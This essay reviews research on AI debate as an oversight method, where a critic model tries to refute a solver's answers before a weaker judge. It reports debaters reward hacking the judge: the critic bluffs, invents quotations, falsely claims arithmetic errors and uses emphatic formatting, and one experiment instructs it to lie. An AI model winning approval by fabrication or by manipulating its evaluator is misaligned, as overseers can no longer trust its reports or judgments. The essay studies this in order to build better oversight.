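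Kenton and colleagues also played debaters from different stages of training against each other. Bob got better at beating a given Alice for roughly the first quarter of training, and Alice kept improving until about 40% of the way through. After that, neither made consistent progress. These win rates don't show whether Bob learned to win by refuting Alice's arguments.

Bob might also help simply because any objection makes the judge read more carefully. Preliminary runs are mild evidence against this, because Alice did no better with a critic that didn't learn than with no critic at all. If objections only reminded the judge to be careful, those from an untrained critic should have helped about as much as those from a trained one. But Alice could have learned to write solutions that the untrained critic handled badly.

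Learning to refute may also be harder than learning to persuade because refutations generalise less. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, Alice's skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than her skill at solving them. They attribute this to the judge making similar mistakes on many problems, while the mathematics differs from one to the next. The same plausibly applies to Bob, who can put bold text in any critique but can use a refutation only against the flaw it describes.

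The game's rules also make a refutation less valuable. A solution with a bad step can still reach the right final answer, so the judge might have to work out that answer itself to know whether Bob's objection mattered.

### Taking away the last word

To test a longer debate, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. The judge was then unlikely to solve the problems itself, so it had to rely more on the debaters. Its verdicts stayed reliable longest when Alice could rebut Bob, less long when Bob had the last word, and shortest when Alice had no opponent. With the rebuttal, Alice's accuracy nearly matched her accuracy in the two-turn debate with the normal judge. Kenton and colleagues had found no benefit from the rebuttal in preliminary runs with the normal judge.

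Giving Alice a rebuttal didn't make Bob a better critic. In the two-turn game with the weakened judge, he mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. Nearly all his valid points were about copying mistakes. He behaved much the same in the three-turn game, and Alice responded with capital letters and accusations of her own. But the judge focused more on the mathematics than in the two-turn game, and Alice's opening solutions improved.

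Bob kept bluffing after he lost the last word, so speaking last can't be the only reason he bluffed. Speaking last may still have made his bluffs more effective, since the verdicts improved once Alice could reply. But the extra turn also gave the judge more information, and the design can't separate the two effects. The descriptions of Bob's behaviour come from reading transcripts, so a moderate change could have gone unnoticed.

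Bob sometimes pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning when debating before the normal judge, but he relied on fabrication with the weakened one. The debaters started from the same model in both cases, so he presumably had similar refutations available, but the weakened judge gave him less reason to use them.

### Training Bob to tell the truth

Bob's reward stopped rising early in the main runs, so Kenton and colleagues trained him alone, with the true answers, on solutions from a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash. In these trials, he learned to classify solutions but was slow to lead the judge to the true verdict.

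Poor credit assignment between turns can't explain the slow learning, because Bob wrote only one message. A reward that favored dishonesty can't explain it either, since Bob now gained by confirming right solutions as well as by attacking wrong ones. The cause may still be a judge whose verdicts were noisy or rarely changed in response to arguments, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests the second.

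Bob's success at classification also doesn't prove that he could refute Alice. He can solve the problem in private, get a different answer from hers and conclude that she is wrong without finding her mistake. He then earns full reward for classifying but has no specific flaw to show the judge. He may have been slow to persuade the judge partly because he rarely sampled a good refutation. The two learning curves aren't directly comparable, because one reward depends on Bob's accuracy and the other also depends on the judge's.

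In another trial in the same paper, Alice had no opponent and had to write her solution as short numbered steps, losing reward if she broke the format. The judge still gave one verdict on the whole solution, so the trial did not test whether rewarding individual steps would work. Alice's accuracy peaked lower than under the ordinary reward and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues suspect that keeping to the format took capacity away from the mathematics.

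### Choosing the best of many critiques

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment simulated stronger debaters by selecting from sampled messages instead of training. For each question, its researchers sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model judged the probability that the solution was right. This took about 52,500 messages and about $500 per question. A best-of-10 critic, for example, draws ten critiques and uses the one that hurts Alice most.

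Suppose the pool contains N critiques, ranked from least to most damaging. A best-of-n critic uses the one with rank r with probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 critiques to choose from, a critic that picks at random uses the most damaging one 2% of the time, while a best-of-10 critic uses it 18% of the time. If one of the 50 identifies the flaw and the judge responds to it, selection alone makes refutation nine times as common. The method requires no credit assignment because it compares the effects of whole critiques on the judge.

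The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both debaters on 28 questions, covering programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised Alice's win rate but lowered her accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic corrected this and also helped on the proofs. Replacing that critic with a best-of-10 critic barely changed Alice's accuracy on any of the three tasks. Adding a rebuttal helped on programming and the puzzles but hurt on the proofs, and selecting the best rebuttals also changed little.

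Despite the average, selecting critiques did help on five of ten programming questions, because the best ones found an input on which Alice's program failed. On another question, no critique found such an input, and selecting the most damaging ones lowered Alice's accuracy. So selection could find a refutation if the pool contained one, but otherwise it favoured critiques that were persuasive without refuting the program. Inspecting the pool shows whether Bob never samples a refutation or the judge ignores it, which is very hard to tell from a training curve.

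Even the successful example is slightly flawed. The program used the formula NM(NM + N − 1) for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point on a star with N arms of length M. Two critiques tested it on two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6. One calculated 6 and concluded that the formula worked there, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The other calculated 4, and the judge put the chance at zero. The right answer is 5, so the second critique had found a real counterexample, but the judge rewarded it fully despite its wrong arithmetic.

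These results seem to conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues, whose frozen critics did not help. The experiments may differ because they put different amounts of optimization pressure on Alice. Choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions to one question can't teach her a trick that works on every question, but a long training run can. A fixed critic could therefore be good enough for mild selection but fail once Alice has had thousands of chances to learn its weaknesses. The number of questions was also small, and Arcadia Alignment found the uncertainty too large to rule out a benefit from stronger critics.

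Its critics were also at a disadvantage because they could not reason privately. They often raised several false objections before a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust them by the time they reached it. A critic that could discard false objections in private might have gained more from selection.

### When the first critique is enough

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests untrained debaters on 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in the three pairings of debater and judge where it helped. The rebuttals after the critic's first message added almost nothing, since the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94–99% of cases.

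Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems and found that debate beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of task and models. For those five, the judge's scores were:

| Task | Debaters and judge | Solution alone | With the critic's first message | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
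| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |

The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones. In the last row, the judge did as well with the solution alone as with debate. Debate still beat consultancy there because one-sided argument lowered the score to 0.682.

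Unlike a trained Bob, this critic can agree with the solution, so the side it takes is itself useful information. Its results therefore don't show that Bob needs only one turn and that credit assignment across turns is unnecessary. The judge seems to rely heavily on which side the critic takes. On programming with the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong, though some of that drop would happen anyway because the critic is more often wrong on hard problems. Elasky and colleagues describe the judge's behaviour as probably closer to rubber-stamping than to checking.

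If Bob always attacks, the judge learns nothing from which side he takes. Only the content of his critique can help, and a rebuttal might then matter more. One commenter made the related objection that a critic who is free to agree is a grading aid, so the study doesn't test adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agree that their debate isn't adversarial. They also leave open whether rebuttals that don't change verdicts might still help in training.

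### Where credit could have gone missing

The designs vary in whether credit could get lost between the critic's turns:

| Experiment | Critic's turns | Who speaks last | Could credit get lost between them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen runs, two-turn version | 1 | Critic | No |
| Qwen runs, four-turn version | 2 | Critic | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues, two-turn game | 1 | Critic | No |
| Kenton and colleagues, three-turn game | 1 | Alice | No |
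| Kenton and colleagues, Bob trained on true answers | 1 | Critic | No |
| Arcadia Alignment | 1 | Critic, or Alice if she rebuts | No, nobody learns |
| Elasky and colleagues | Several | Both speak at once | No, nobody learns |

Bluffing, quibbling and emphatic language all appeared in games where Bob had only one turn, so better credit assignment across turns wouldn't have prevented them. Only the habit of agreeing first requires a second turn, and given the number of debates, poor credit assignment probably didn't cause that either.

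Training could still have assigned credit poorly within a turn, where the private reasoning in which a debater found a flaw may get no more credit than the decision to use capitals. None of these experiments tests whether assigning credit more finely within a message would produce more refutations.

A mixture of refutation and rhetoric also does not necessarily indicate faulty credit assignment, because even the exact gradient favoured emphasis at first in the four-turn example.

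Debaters may learn more slowly in longer debates for reasons besides credit assignment. Brown, Kirch and colleagues considered harder credit assignment as a cause of slower learning in their self-play runs, but thought a failure to generalise between groups of questions was more likely.

### Does it matter if the critic lies?

Kenton and colleagues argue that Bob's conduct mostly doesn't matter in itself, because developers keep only Alice's first answer. They compare him to a defence attorney who makes the strongest possible case whatever the truth is. Bob may even lie, as long as the pressure on Alice makes her answers more correct.

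One of their experiments supports this. They told Bob to push the weakened judge towards the wrong verdict, and told Alice to give wrong answers. Alice soon ignored her instructions, since solving the problems was an easier way to win. Throughout training, Bob claimed there were errors in correct arithmetic, and the judge often accepted these claims. Yet Alice's best accuracy was about the same as in debates without these instructions.

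Bob's honesty may not matter for its own sake, but the argument depends on his lies winning less often against right answers than against wrong ones. If he can win equally often against both, Alice has no reason to be right. Something like this seems to have happened in the preliminary runs without a word limit, where Bob won almost every debate and Alice's accuracy collapsed.

Some flaws are hard to explain within the 150-word limit that restrains the debaters, and a judge who never hears the explanation may reward Alice for a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this and say that Bob's judge hacking doesn't inspire confidence.

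Their own case for debate raises a more basic objection. They hope debate will prevent training from rewarding bad behaviour, because a model that is rewarded for cheating on one task may learn more generally that the ends justify the means. But training also rewards Bob for inventing quotations, and Bob and Alice share the same weights, so the model keeps what it learned from writing his messages even if they are discarded at deployment.

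Perhaps the model learns to lie only when prompted to be Bob. In the two-turn debates, Alice didn't develop the impersonations she used when she had no opponent, which is mildly reassuring. But the experiments measured her accuracy in mathematics, which can't show whether she became less honest elsewhere. Training Bob with separate weights would keep his habits out of the deployed model. It would also double the memory needed and could let one debater become much stronger than the other, which self-play was meant to prevent.
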